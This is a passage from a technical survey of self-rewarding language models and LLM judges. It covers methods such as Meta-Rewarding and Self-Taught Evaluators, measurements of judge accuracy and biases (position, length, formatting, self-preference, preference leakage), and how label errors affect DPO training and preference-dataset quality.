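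Checking a finished sudoku takes less work than solving one, and a similar difference could let a model learn from its own judgements. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure it as the generation–verification gap:

$$\text{gap}(f, g) = J\big(f[w(\hat u_g)]\big) - J(f).$$

Here $J(f)$ is the average quality of generator $f$'s responses, and $f[w(\hat u_g)]$ is the same generator after reweighting its responses by judge $g$'s scores $\hat u_g$. The simplest reweighting drops every response that scores below a threshold. In self-judging, $f$ and $g$ are the same model.

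Suppose 40% of a model's answers are right, and as a judge it accepts 80% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it accepts 32 right ones and 24 wrong ones. The accepted answers are therefore 57% right, a gap of 17 points over the full set. If the model accepted right and wrong answers at the same rate, the gap would be zero, and training on the accepted answers would teach it nothing about correctness.

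Song and colleagues sampled 128 responses to each prompt from pretrained models of many sizes and measured how much accuracy rose when each model filtered its own responses. On maths problems, the smallest models gained nothing with nearly any way of judging. On factual questions, every Qwen2 model gained less than one point, including the 72-billion-parameter version, which answered 41% correctly. A model that has not learned a fact has little basis for recognising it. Solutions to 4-by-4 sudoku puzzles are easy to check in principle, but only the largest models could check them well enough to benefit. Qwen2 72B solved 8.8% of the puzzles and gained 17.0 points from filtering, while the versions with 7 billion parameters or fewer gained nothing.

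In experiments that used different models to generate and judge responses, a larger judge widened the gap and a larger generator narrowed it, since a stronger model's mistakes are harder to spot. A model that judges its own responses is both generator and judge, so its responses become harder to judge as they improve.

A model that judges its own responses is likely to produce the worst labels in the subjects where it most needs to improve. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) compares models' accuracy at a task with their accuracy at judging it and finds correlations of 0.80 for maths, 0.71 for general knowledge and 0.90 for programming. *S2J* (2025) finds that models solve problems less well when asked to judge answers than when asked to solve the problems directly. To address this, it has the judge solve the problem first and rewards it for both the solution and the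 verdict.

### Meta-Rewarding: judging the judgements

After the first round, Yuan and colleagues trained the model only on pairs of responses, so any further improvement in its judging was a side effect. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) adds pairs of judgements to the training data. The same model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, serves as an actor that writes responses, a judge that scores them and a meta-judge that compares two judgements of the same response.

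For each prompt, the actor writes seven responses and the judge scores each one 11 times. The average scores determine the response pair. For the judgement pair, the method takes the response whose 11 scores vary most, and the meta-judge compares the judgements of that response two at a time, in both orders. Wins in the position the meta-judge favours count for less. A chess-style rating system uses the wins to rank the judgements, and the top and bottom ones become the chosen and rejected judgements.

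Pairing responses by score alone made the model's responses longer in every round, because the judge gave long ones higher scores. The researchers therefore treated similar scores as equal. If the scores for a prompt run from $S_{\min}$ to $S_{\max}$, the chosen response is the shortest one scoring at least $S_{\max} - \rho(S_{\max} - S_{\min})$, and the rejected response is the longest one scoring at most $S_{\min} + \rho(S_{\max} - S_{\min})$. With scores from 3 to 5 and $\rho = 0.4$, these are the shortest response at 4.2 or above and the longest at 3.8 or below. The researchers also dropped pairs of judgements in which the chosen one was very long, because the meta-judge had the same bias.

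The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, which adjust for the length of the responses.

| | Self-rewarding with length control | Meta-Rewarding |
|---|---|---|
| After SFT on judging examples | 25.5% | 25.5% |
| Round 1 | 26.9% | 27.9% |
| Round 2 | 30.4% | 32.7% |
| Round 3 | 34.9% | 35.5% |
| Round 4 | 35.5% | 39.4% |

Most of Meta-Rewarding's lead over self-rewarding appears in round 4, although the model trained on judgement pairs only in rounds 1 and 2. The two runs also used different values of $\rho$ in round 4, so the meta-judge may not explain the whole lead. The model's judging improved only slightly. On 170 pairs of responses, the final Meta-Rewarding model agreed with GPT-4 57.4% of the time, compared with 56.0% for the original Llama model and 53.0% for self-rewarding.

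The meta-judge developed a bias towards higher scores. After one round of training, it chose the judgement that gave the higher score in 98% of comparisons, up from 63%. Training on judgement pairs then mainly taught the judge to give higher scores, and its average score rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5 over two rounds. The researchers concede that with nearly every response scored close to the maximum, the scores were less useful for telling which was better.

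### Judges trained against known answers

The meta-judge drifted because it had no outside check on which judgement was right. Constructed pairs can provide one. In *Self-Taught Evaluators*, Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024) had the open model Mixtral answer a user's instruction, then write a similar but different instruction and a good answer to that. The second answer is fluent but fits the original instruction badly, so it becomes the rejected response.

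The judge, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, wrote up to 15 judgements of each pair, with reasoning. The researchers kept one that picked the known winner and discarded the pair if none did. They then trained the judge on the kept judgements using SFT. In each round, the newest judge wrote the judgements, but training restarted from the original Llama model. Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 75.4% to 83.9% after one round and 88.3% after five. The same kind of training with human labels from the HelpSteer2 dataset reached 85.6%.

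The judge's accuracy on RewardBench's difficult chat questions rose from 58.9% to 84.2%. Its agreement with people rose less, from 65.5% to 71.0% on HelpSteer2's test set and from 77.8% to 78.9% on MT-Bench. The judge may have learned mainly to detect good answers to a different question, since every rejected response in its training data had that fault.

DPO can train a judge on unsound judgements as well as sound ones, whereas SFT uses only sound ones. *J4R* (2025) describes a typical way to make the pairs of judgements for DPO. A teacher model judges each labelled pair of responses 20 times, and a judgement with the right verdict serves as the chosen example and one with the wrong verdict as the rejected example. Ye (2025) reports in *Learning LLM-as-a-Judge for Preference Alignment* that a judge trained with DPO on its own contrasting judgements outperformed an ordinary reward model trained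 on the same preference data.

In *Direct Judgement Preference Optimization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) scaled this up to 680,000 examples. They used three kinds of preference pair, which teach a judge to write useful critiques, reach accurate verdicts and understand what makes a response good or bad. They trained judges with 8, 12 and 70 billion parameters and tested them on 13 benchmarks. Even the smallest judge beat GPT-4o on the seven that involve comparing two responses.

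A judge's benchmark accuracy does not guarantee that its labels make better training data. *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability* (2025) tested the labels directly, using a 32-billion-parameter judge trained with SFT and DPO to label pairs for another model. That model scored 7.79, compared with 7.68 when GPT-4o supplied the labels. The difference is small, but it suggests that a trained open judge can replace a commercial one.

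### A dataset made entirely by one model

Yuan and colleagues still relied on human examples and on another model's prompts. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Models via Fully Self-Synthetic Data*, removed both with a method called Self-Alignment Optimization (SAO). They had a finished chat model write one prompt for each persona drawn from a public collection, then write two responses to each prompt and pick the better one. The default dataset has 60,000 pairs. They trained the model with SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference model and divides each response's log-probability by its length.

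The table compares SAO to SimPO training on UltraFeedback, whose labels come from outside the model. The general average covers six tests of knowledge, reasoning and maths.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | General average |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 51.1% | 74.3 |
| + SAO | 69.2% | 74.4 |
| + UltraFeedback | 72.4% | 70.4 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 22.9% | 68.2 |
| + SAO | 33.3% | 68.2 |
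| + UltraFeedback | 53.7% | 67.7 |

For Gemma, SAO improved chat almost as much as the external data did, without reducing general ability as the external data did. For Llama, its gain in chat was only a third of that from the external data. An experiment with both models points to a likely reason. Yin and colleagues trained Gemma on 10,000 prompts, varying which of the two models wrote the responses and which judged them, and used Qwen2-72B to score the results.

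| Responses by | Judged by | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 39.3% | 56.5% |
| Gemma | Gemma | 74.1% | 70.3% |
| Llama | Gemma | 72.7% | 67.3% |
| Gemma | Llama | 34.4% | 58.4% |
| Llama | Llama | 34.4% | 59.3% |

Changing the writer made little difference, but replacing Gemma with Llama as the judge removed most of the gain. Llama-3-8B was not a good judge, so self-judging seems to suit models that already judge well.

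Gemma's own labels also beat GPT-4o's, with a length-controlled win rate of 70.3% against 63.4%, but GPT-4o-mini's labels did slightly better still, at 71.5%. On the ordinary win rate, Gemma's labels did better than GPT-4o-mini's, at 74.0% against 68.5%, though response length heavily affects this measure. When the researchers chose the shorter response in every pair, the trained model's win rate fell to 3.3%.

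Without personas, 45.7% of the prompts were repeats and the win rate was 62.5%, about 10 points lower than with them. The win rate levelled off after 10,000 pairs.

### Why the gains run out

As a model improves, its worst responses improve along with its best ones. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, ran four rounds of self-rewarding on Llama-3.1-8B and had GPT-4o-mini score the pairs. The gap between chosen and rejected responses shrank to a ninth of its original size. They argue that this starves DPO of a training signal. For one pair with margin $m$, the gradient of the loss is

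$$-\beta\,\big(1-\sigma(m)\big)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big].$$

If $y_w$ and $y_l$ are near-paraphrases, raising the probability of one and lowering that of the other pushes the same parameters in almost opposite directions, so the bracketed term shrinks towards zero. The researchers prove that the term's size is at most a constant times the distance between the model's internal representations of the two responses. But the constant can differ from pair to pair, so the proof doesn't establish how quickly the training signal weakens as the responses become more similar.

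Similarity cannot be the whole problem, because CLAIR's corrected responses are deliberately close to the originals and still train a model well. The difference that remains in CLAIR's pairs is a real improvement, while in self-rewarding it may be mostly noise in the judge's scores. If the judge's error has a standard deviation of 1 point, as assumed earlier, the share of wrong labels rises from 0.6% at a gap of 2.5 points to 39% at a ninth of that gap.

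The proposed fix takes the two responses from different stages of training. The rejected response comes from the initial model, unless the current model has written a lower-scoring one. To find better chosen responses, the researchers train a temporary copy on these pairs and have it answer the same prompts. Two rounds of this, which take about as much computation as four ordinary rounds, gave a length-controlled win rate of 27.9%, against 19.9% for self-rewarding. Changing only the rejected responses gave 25.7% over four rounds. The initial model may have habits that the current one has lost, and those habits would then predict which response is labelled rejected, as happens when two different models write the pair.

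### How many rounds help

In most measurements, self-judging stops helping after two to four rounds. Song and colleagues found that the generation–verification gap on school maths problems fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for models from 7 to 72 billion parameters. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024), length-controlled win rates dropped in the third round for both self-judging and the paper's own method, possibly because every round reused the same prompts, according to the paper.

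The more recent results are similar. In *TPMM-DPO* (2026), repeated DPO peaked at 28.7% in the second round and fell to 23.4% in the third. Using a weighted blend of earlier models as the reference raised the third-round result to 38.8%. *ImProver 2* (2026), which trains a model to restructure mathematical proofs, reports that most of the gain came in the first two or three rounds. The paper suggests the gains levelled off because the model had already learned the most common and useful changes. SAO was still improving in its second round, with a length-controlled win rate of 74.1%, but Yin and colleagues do not report a third.

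A model can also become more confident in its mistakes. An error it has learned will tend to make it both write a false answer and score that answer highly. If the judge prefers the false answer in 70% of the pairs that contain one false and one true answer, most of those pairs will push the model towards the false answer, and it will generate that answer more often in the next round. Song and colleagues saw signs of this after several rounds, when their model had become more likely to find the right answer within a few attempts but less likely to find it within many. They suspect that the model had failed to recognise rare correct answers and had settled on common wrong ones.

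A model can be trained to agree with its own majority vote, without any written judgement. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, reports that accuracy rises at first and then falls while the model's self-assigned reward approaches its maximum, often until the model gives the same answer to every problem. Self-rewarding need not fail in the same way, because a judge that reads the responses can overrule the majority. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) gives a theory of such collapses but does not cover self-judging models.

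Several other methods are meant to improve the check itself. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) has the model judge individual steps in maths, where judging whole responses had worked poorly. *HarnessRL* (2026) revises the tasks and criteria as the model changes, because rubric scores can become uniformly high or low during reinforcement learning. It keeps a revision only after measuring its effect on the current model. Song and colleagues accepted a response only if it passed several kinds of self-check. For Qwen2 1.5B, two checks gave gaps of 5.3 and 2.8 points separately and 7.7 points together.

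A better external judge also helps. When Wang, Wang and colleagues replaced self-judging with the 13-billion-parameter judge Auto-J, both ordinary self-rewarding and their repaired version improved. The 6-billion-parameter version of Auto-J did about as well as self-judging.

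## How often judge labels are wrong, and in what direction

Much of the confidence in judge models goes back to *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng et al., 2023), in which GPT-4 picked the same winner as a person in over 80% of comparisons, about as often as two people agreed with each other. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) notes that GPT-4 in that study matched human agreement on writing and role-play but agreed with people less on maths and reasoning, where it made errors that anyone could check.

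### Agreement, kappa and accuracy

Agreement is the share of comparisons in which the judge and a person pick the same response. The person's own mistakes limit the agreement an accurate judge can reach. Two people who each pick the better response 89% of the time, with independent errors, agree with each other 80% of the time. Even a perfect judge would agree with either of them only 89% of the time. Agreement can also overstate a judge's accuracy, because mistakes the judge shares with people count as correct answers.

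Some agreement is luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement that two raters would reach by chance, given how often each of them uses each label. Nandakishore (2026), in *CLM-as-a-Judge*, gives an extreme case. A small open model called CLM-v0.1-8B had to say whether responses contained made-up facts. It gave the same answer every time and was right on 58.1% of the items, because that happened to be the correct answer for 58.1% of them. Chance agreement was therefore also 58.1%, and kappa was zero.

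When a judge chooses between two responses and each is equally likely to be the better one, $p_e$ is 0.5 and kappa is twice the accuracy minus one. A judge that is right 85% of the time has a kappa of 0.70.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges and found a much larger gap between agreement and kappa on MT-Bench. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people 84.9% of the time, but its kappa was 0.511. Most of the gap probably comes from ties, because the agreement figure leaves out comparisons that people called ties, while kappa seems to include them. The paper attributes the gap to chance agreement among three labels (A, B and tie), but if those labels were equally common, chance agreement ($p_e$) would be one third and 84.9% agreement would give a kappa of 0.77.

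Checking a judge's labels against known answers avoids the problem of human disagreement, but this only works where someone can establish which response is right. JudgeBench, for example, contains 350 pairs in areas such as maths and coding, labelled by correctness instead of taste.

A judge can be consistent and still be biased or inaccurate. Test–retest reliability is a judge's agreement with itself when it sees the same items again. Qwen3 8B scored 0.992 for this in Norman and colleagues' tests, yet it had the strongest position bias of all 21 judges and was right on only 64.5% of JudgeBench pairs. Swapping the order of the responses changed CLM-v0.1-8B's verdict on just 0.02% of items, but its accuracy on JudgeBench was 47.5%, no better than chance.

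### Accuracy by benchmark and by task

Norman and colleagues ran their tests in March and April 2026. They switched off the built-in reasoning of several models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so these scores may understate what the models can do.

| Judge | MT-Bench (agreement with people) | RewardBench (accuracy) | JudgeBench (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 95.6% | 96.4% |
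| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 94.3% | 95.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 83.3% | 94.4% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.6% | 94.0% | 81.2% |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 88.3% | 66.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 89.2% | 66.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 81.0% | 82.9% | 64.5% |

These judges score almost the same on MT-Bench, probably because the best ones are close to the limit that disagreement between human raters puts on any judge's score. Their JudgeBench scores differ widely. GPT-4o, which labelled the Tülu 3 pairs, agrees with human preferences about as often as GPT-5.4 but gets a third of the JudgeBench pairs wrong. A judge's error rate therefore depends on how hard the pairs are, and a dataset of close, technical responses will contain more wrong labels than one that pairs good responses with poor ones.

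A small specialised model can beat a large general one on some of these tests. In Nandakishore's experiments, the 8-billion-parameter reward model Skywork-Reward-V2 scored 97.6% on RewardBench, above every judge in the table, but its 76.4% on JudgeBench was well below Claude Opus 4.6's score.

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, built a harder successor to RewardBench, mostly from unpublished prompts by real users. For most tasks, the judge has to find the one good response among four, so guessing gives 25%. The tasks test different things:

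- **Factuality:** spotting invented or mistaken claims
- **Focus:** recognising the response that addresses the question
- **Maths:** finding the correct solution
- **Precise instructions:** checking rules such as "Answer without the letter u"
- **Safety:** telling when a model should comply and when it should refuse

A sixth task, with several equally good answers, uses a different scoring method.

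Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, ran GPT-5.4 and several other judges on the five main tasks, again without reasoning. Each judge scored each of the four responses separately, on a scale of 1 to 10. The table compares a single score with the mean of eight scores from a prompt that has one extra sentence about what matters for the task. The last column has Malik and colleagues' mid-2025 results for a Skywork reward model.

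| Task | GPT-5.4, one score | GPT-5.4, eight scores and criterion | Claude Haiku 4.5, eight scores and criterion | Skywork-Reward-V2 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 76.4% | 89.1% | 86.1% | 84.6% |
| Focus | 70.1% | 82.8% | 82.2% | 98.4% |
| Maths | 61.2% | 79.2% | 89.6% | 77.6% |
| Precise instructions | 34.0% | 48.8% | 68.1% | 66.3% |
| Safety | 87.3% | 93.2% | 94.0% | 96.7% |

A preference dataset would have fewer wrong labels than these percentages imply. Lail and Markham count a tie as a mistake, and 20.4% of GPT-5.4's single-score results were ties. If those were ties for first place, GPT-5.4 preferred a wrong response outright in only about 8% of cases. Using eight scores and the criterion cut ties to 3.2%, but outright mistakes rose to about 13%, because some ties were resolved in favor of a wrong response. Choosing among four responses is also harder than choosing between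 two. When Nandakishore turned the same items into pairs, Qwen3-32B's accuracy rose from 73.2% to 82.7%.

Most of the improvement in the table came from repeated scoring. The extra sentence helped less reliably. It raised GPT-5.4's single-score accuracy in maths by 12 points but lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's maths accuracy from 89.0% to 75.3% when that model scored each response eight times.

Every judge here does worst on precise instructions, the area that ordinary software can check most easily. Malik and colleagues used short programs to check which responses followed the instructions, and a developer can label pairs the same way, without a judge. For factuality, Malik and colleagues had two language models assess each response and kept only the labels on which both agreed. Any mistake that both models made is therefore part of the benchmark, and a judge that makes the same mistake will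 score higher than it should.

### The same accuracy with opposite mistakes

In maths and other subjects with definite answers, a developer can give the judge the correct answer. Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested ten recent reasoning models as judges, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. They gave each judge a question from Humanity's Last Exam (a set of very hard questions), the correct answer and a response by Gemini 3.1 Pro, and asked it whether the response was right. Average accuracy was 96.5%.

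That figure is probably a little high. For 553 of the 600 questions, Vaugrante and Hagendorff took the judges' own consensus as the truth, so mistakes that nearly all the judges made would not count.

The judges' remaining errors went in different directions. Vaugrante and Hagendorff define leniency as the share of a judge's errors in which it accepts a wrong response. More detailed prompts lowered leniency by 28.9 percentage points, and changing the model shifted it by up to 56.1 points, while accuracy barely changed. A low or medium reasoning setting changed neither leniency nor accuracy.

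If a developer pairs responses that a judge marked right with responses it marked wrong, a lenient judge will put some wrong answers among the chosen responses, and a strict judge will put some right answers among the rejected ones. Leniency matters less with numerical scores, because a preference label depends only on the difference between two scores. A judge that gives every response one point too many still ranks them correctly.

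### Position

Norman and colleagues measured position bias by showing each MT-Bench pair in both orders and counting how often each position won. A judge without the bias picks the first position 50% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6's rate was 0.4 percentage points from 50%, GPT-5.4's was 8.3, Gemini 2.5 Flash's was 12.5 and Qwen3 8B's was 19.2.

The flip rate is more useful for labelling. It is the share of pairs on which the judge changes its verdict when the responses swap places. If a judge picks whichever response comes first on 15 of 100 pairs and whichever comes second on 5, its flip rate is 20%, but its position bias is only 5 points because the two tendencies partly cancel. On each of those 20 pairs, one order gives the right label and the other gives the wrong one, so a developer who shows each pair once, in random order, can expect about 10 wrong labels from them.

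Judges flip more often on hard pairs. The median rate among 16 judges was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, and GPT-4o-mini's rate rose from 12.7% to 38.0%. But Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped less on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench, presumably because they could usually tell which answer was correct.

Judging both orders is the standard remedy, and dropping the pairs that flip makes the labels cleaner but leaves less data. In Together AI's *Fine-tuning open LLM judges to outperform GPT-5.2* (2026), GPT-5.2 judged 297 pairs from RewardBench 2 in both orders. It picked the right response in 183, picked the wrong one in 43 and tied in 71, many of them apparently because the two orders disagreed. Without the ties, its accuracy was 81%. However, the judges in this experiment averaged only 10% on the Focus task. GPT-5.4 scored 70% on that task in Lail and Markham's tests, where it scored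 each response once and had twice as many to choose from, so something in Together AI's setup probably went wrong.

A reward model scores each response separately, so there is almost no opportunity for position bias. Nandakishore measured a flip rate of 0.2% for Skywork-Reward-V2, compared with 21.9% for Qwen3-8B as a judge.

### Length

Norman and colleagues found almost no length bias in the 21 judges they tested. For every judge, the correlation between its verdict and the difference in length between the two responses was below 0.011. They conclude that length bias has shrunk considerably since 2023, though they tested only one prompt.

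A correlation near zero does not rule out length bias, because it doesn't account for which response was better. If the shorter response is usually better, a good judge should favour shorter responses, and a judge that favours neither length wrongly picks longer responses more often than shorter ones. In Nandakishore's results, Qwen3-8B picked the longer response in 34.2% of the pairs where the shorter one was correct. The other figures imply that it was wrong in fewer than 20% of the pairs where the longer one was correct. Skywork-Reward-V2 picked the longer response in only 8.2% of the pairs where the shorter one was correct.

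The remedies in use change the set of pairs and leave the judge as it is. The LLM-jp-4 and Olmo 3 teams, for instance, dropped pairs whose two responses differed greatly in length. This removes the pairs where length could have influenced the judge most, but also some where the longer response really was better.

### Formatting

*RM-Bench* (2024) tests whether a reward model prefers substance to style. It presents correct and incorrect responses in several styles, from short plain text to long text with headings and lists. In the hard pairs, the incorrect response has the more elaborate style. Most reward models did no better than chance on these. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, the best at the time, chose the correct response in 28.4% of the hard maths pairs and 30.7% of the hard coding pairs, so it ranked the incorrect response higher more than twice as often as the correct one.

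Two years later, Nandakishore measured Skywork-Reward-V2 at 92.3% across the whole benchmark. The hard pairs make up a third of that average, so the model must have got at least 77% of them right even if it made no mistakes on the others. The general-purpose judges Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B scored 67.6% and 72.6%. Training can evidently remove most of a reward model's bias toward formatting, but a developer cannot assume that an ordinary chat model has had such training.

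A simple precaution is to strip headings, bold text and bullet points from both responses before judging them. This doesn't suit prompts that ask for a particular format.

### Self-preference

A judge may favour its own responses because they resemble text it would generate, or because they are good. An experiment needs an independent measure of quality to separate the two explanations.

Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, studied Llama 3.1 judges with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. For each of 100 news articles, they collected the article's human-written summary and summaries from four models, including the judge itself. The judge compared the summaries in pairs, in both orders, and its probabilities served as scores. Schaffelder and Gatt then fine-tuned each judge on answers to general questions, written by one model, several models or people, and repeated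 the test.

The table gives differences in average score. For the 70B judge, the rows for model-written data use generators of about its own size.

| Judge | Fine-tuning data | Own summaries minus others | Model-written minus human-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | None | 0.258 | 0.558 |
| | One model | 0.193 | 0.368 |
| | Several models | 0.159 | 0.309 |
| | People | −0.013 | −0.013 |
| Llama 70B | None | 0.238 | 0.620 |
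| | One model | 0.179 | 0.613 |
| | Several models | 0.126 | 0.608 |
| | People | 0.060 | 0.498 |

The preference for model-written summaries is close to the maximum. With five summaries competing, the difference in the last column cannot exceed 0.625. The 70B judge's value of 0.620 means that it assigned the human summary, on average, less than a 1% chance of being better. Fine-tuning on human data raised that chance only to about 10%.

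Whether this is bias depends on how good the human summaries were, and Schaffelder and Gatt did not ask people to compare them with the models' summaries. The models' summaries could have been better. Familiarity may well also play a part, since human text was much less predictable to the 8B model than its own text, with a median perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text) of 7.04 compared with 1.32.

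It is also unclear whether fine-tuning on human data removed the 8B judge's bias. After fine-tuning, the judge gave every source of summaries an average score of almost exactly 50%. An unbiased judge would do this if all the summaries were equally good, but so would a judge that had lost the ability to tell them apart.

Until someone settles this, using a judge from a different model family than the generators is safer than trying to fine-tune self-preference away. According to earlier work that Vaugrante and Hagendorff cite, a panel of judges from several families also helps, because no single model's self-preference determines the result.

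### Preference leakage

A judge may not be independent even if it wrote none of the responses. Li and colleagues showed in *Preference Leakage* (2025) that judges also favour models trained on data from a related model. The judge and the model that generated the data may be the same model, one may be derived from the other, or they may belong to the same family.

Their test trains two copies of the same model, one on responses from model A and the other on responses from model B, then has both A and B judge the results. Suppose the first copy wins 60% of comparisons when A judges and 45% when B judges. Both judge the same responses, so the 15-point gap must come from the judges, but it doesn't show which judge is more accurate.

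Preference leakage mostly affects evaluation, where the risk of using one judge for both labelling and scoring also applies to using two related judges. It can also affect labelling when some of the generators were trained on the judge's outputs. Many open chat models were trained on text from OpenAI's models, so a pool of generators that looks varied can contain several relatives of an OpenAI judge. The best protection is to evaluate with people, tests that have definite answers, or a judge from an unrelated family. Some risk remains because few developers publish a full list of the models whose text they trained on.

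### What random errors do in DPO

At the start of DPO, the trained model is identical to the reference model, and every pair gets the same weight. Call the update from a correctly labelled pair $g$. Swapping the labels reverses the update, giving $-g$. If a fraction $e$ of labels is wrong at random, the average update is

$$(1-e)\,g + e\,(-g) = (1-2e)\,g.$$

If a judge's errors are random and affect a fraction $e$ of its labels, $1-2e$ of the signal remains, which is 60% with 20% errors and none with 50%. When either response is equally likely to be the correct one, $1-2e$ is also Cohen's kappa, so the kappa between such a judge's labels and the correct answers estimates how much of the signal the labels preserve.

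More data can make up for a weaker signal. Swapping a label reverses an update but does not make it smaller, so the average update shrinks while the random variation between pairs stays about the same. If a fraction $e$ of the labels are wrong, restoring the original signal-to-noise ratio takes roughly $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many pairs, or 1.6 times as many with 10% errors and 2.8 times with 20%.

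Errors do more damage later in training. Once the model has learned to rank good responses higher, DPO gives correctly labelled pairs less weight and wrongly labelled pairs more. For pairs with margin $m$ in favour of the better response, the average push is proportional to

$$(1-e)\,\sigma(-m) - e\,\sigma(m) = (1-e) - \sigma(m).$$

With 20% of labels wrong, the push at a margin of 1 is 0.07, about a quarter of the 0.27 that perfect labels give. It falls to zero at a margin of 1.39. Beyond that, the wrong labels outweigh the right ones and push the margin back down.

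In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024), Gao, Alon and Metzler added noise to preference labels for summarisation and dialogue. Adding 10 percentage points of noise could lower the trained model's win rate by 30 points. Discarding pairs with low-confidence labels helped against some types of noise but not all.

### What systematic errors do

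Random label errors weaken the training signal, while systematic errors also train the model to share the judge's bias. For example, a judge might mislabel 20 pairs in a set of 100 where the longer response is better half of the time. Those errors could be random, or the judge could have preferred a longer but worse response in all 20.

| | No errors | 20 random errors | 20 errors favouring length |
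|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the better response is chosen | 100 | 80 | 80 |
| Pairs in which the longer response is chosen | 50 | 50 | 70 |

Both judges are 80% accurate, so each picks the better response in 80 pairs and the worse one in 20, a margin of 60 pairs in favour of quality. The second judge also picks the longer response in 70 pairs and the shorter one in 30, a margin of 40 in favour of length. If quality and length are equally easy to learn, its labels push the model towards longer responses two-thirds as strongly as towards better ones. A dataset 100 times as large would have the same proportions, so the model would learn the preference for length more precisely instead of averaging it out.

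Accuracy alone is a poor guide to choosing a judge, because a judge with 75% accuracy and scattered errors may produce better training data than one with 80% accuracy whose errors all favour the same feature, such as length. To detect this kind of bias, a developer needs to take pairs with known answers and compare the judge's error rate when the better response is longer with its error rate when the better response is shorter. Other features can be checked the same way.

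### An audit of five datasets

Djuhera and colleagues checked the labels in five widely used open datasets with FsfairX, a separate reward model based on Llama 3 8B. The largest dataset, TuluDPO, has 272,898 pairs and includes material from UltraFeedback. The others are ORPO (44,218 pairs from several sources), UltraFeedback, HelpSteer2, and Code-Preference-Pairs, whose makers inserted bugs into working programs.

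FsfairX scored the chosen response above the rejected one in only 70–80% of pairs in each of the first four datasets. People rated the responses in HelpSteer2, so the disagreement is not limited to AI feedback. Many HelpSteer2 pairs contain responses of similar quality. Agreement was higher on Code-Preference-Pairs, where the faults are more clear-cut.

The reward model also makes mistakes, so a disagreement rate of 20–30% does not mean that 20–30% of the labels are wrong. If the labels and the reward model are each right 85% of the time and err independently, they disagree on 2 × 0.85 × 0.15 = 25.5% of pairs, although only 15% of the labels are wrong. FsfairX is not fully independent, because its training data included UltraFeedback, which probably made it agree more often with UltraFeedback's labels, including the wrong ones.

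Even an imperfect check can be useful. Under the same assumption, when the check disagrees with the original label, the original label is right half the time. Dropping those pairs therefore removes noise without losing any overall signal, and only about 3% of the remaining labels are wrong. The calculation fails if the check and the original judge share a bias, because they then agree on wrong labels and the filter keeps them.

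Djuhera and colleagues tested this by dropping every pair on which FsfairX disagreed with the label. They trained the SFT versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on each version of the dataset and averaged the scores over 14 benchmarks.

| Dataset | Llama, all pairs | Llama, disputed pairs dropped | Qwen, all pairs | Qwen, disputed pairs dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TuluDPO | 53.96 | 54.94 | 59.56 | 60.48 |
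| UltraFeedback | 51.39 | 52.85 | 58.39 | 59.04 |
| ORPO | 52.09 | 52.96 | 58.52 | 59.09 |
| HelpSteer2 | 50.44 | 51.36 | 57.02 | 58.56 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 50.16 | 50.62 | 58.11 | 58.82 |

All ten scores improved by 0.5 to 1.5 points, although every model trained on fewer pairs. Keeping only the pairs with the largest reward gaps worked less well. On HelpSteer3, a newer human-labelled dataset, this lowered the Llama model's score by 1.08 points, while dropping disputed pairs raised it by 0.72.

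### UltraMix

Djuhera and colleagues then combined the five datasets into a new one, UltraMix. Llama 3.3 70B labelled each prompt by subject, difficulty and quality. The first version kept a pair only if it met all of these conditions:

- The prompt was of good or excellent quality and not very easy.
- FsfairX scored the chosen response above the rejected one.
- The chosen response's score was above the 25th percentile for its dataset, or the 80th for Code-Preference-Pairs.

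After removing duplicates, Djuhera and colleagues had 170,000 pairs. This version beat TuluDPO on average but did worse on code and instruction-following. The filters had removed too many requests for information and reasoning questions. The team then added 17,000 maths and coding pairs, followed by 3,000 information and reasoning pairs with high reward scores but only average prompts.

UltraMix has 190,000 pairs, 30% fewer than TuluDPO, the best of the original datasets. It raised Llama's average from 53.96 to 56.04 and Qwen's from 59.56 to 62.05. It also did better than TuluDPO on all six other models tested, which had 1 billion to 8 billion parameters.

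Cleaner labels explain only part of UltraMix's improvement. Dropping the disputed pairs from TuluDPO gave 0.98 of the 2.08 points that UltraMix gained on Llama, and 0.92 of the 2.49 points on Qwen. The rest must come from the choice of prompts and subjects and from the additional datasets.

Removing individual steps from the recipe points the same way:

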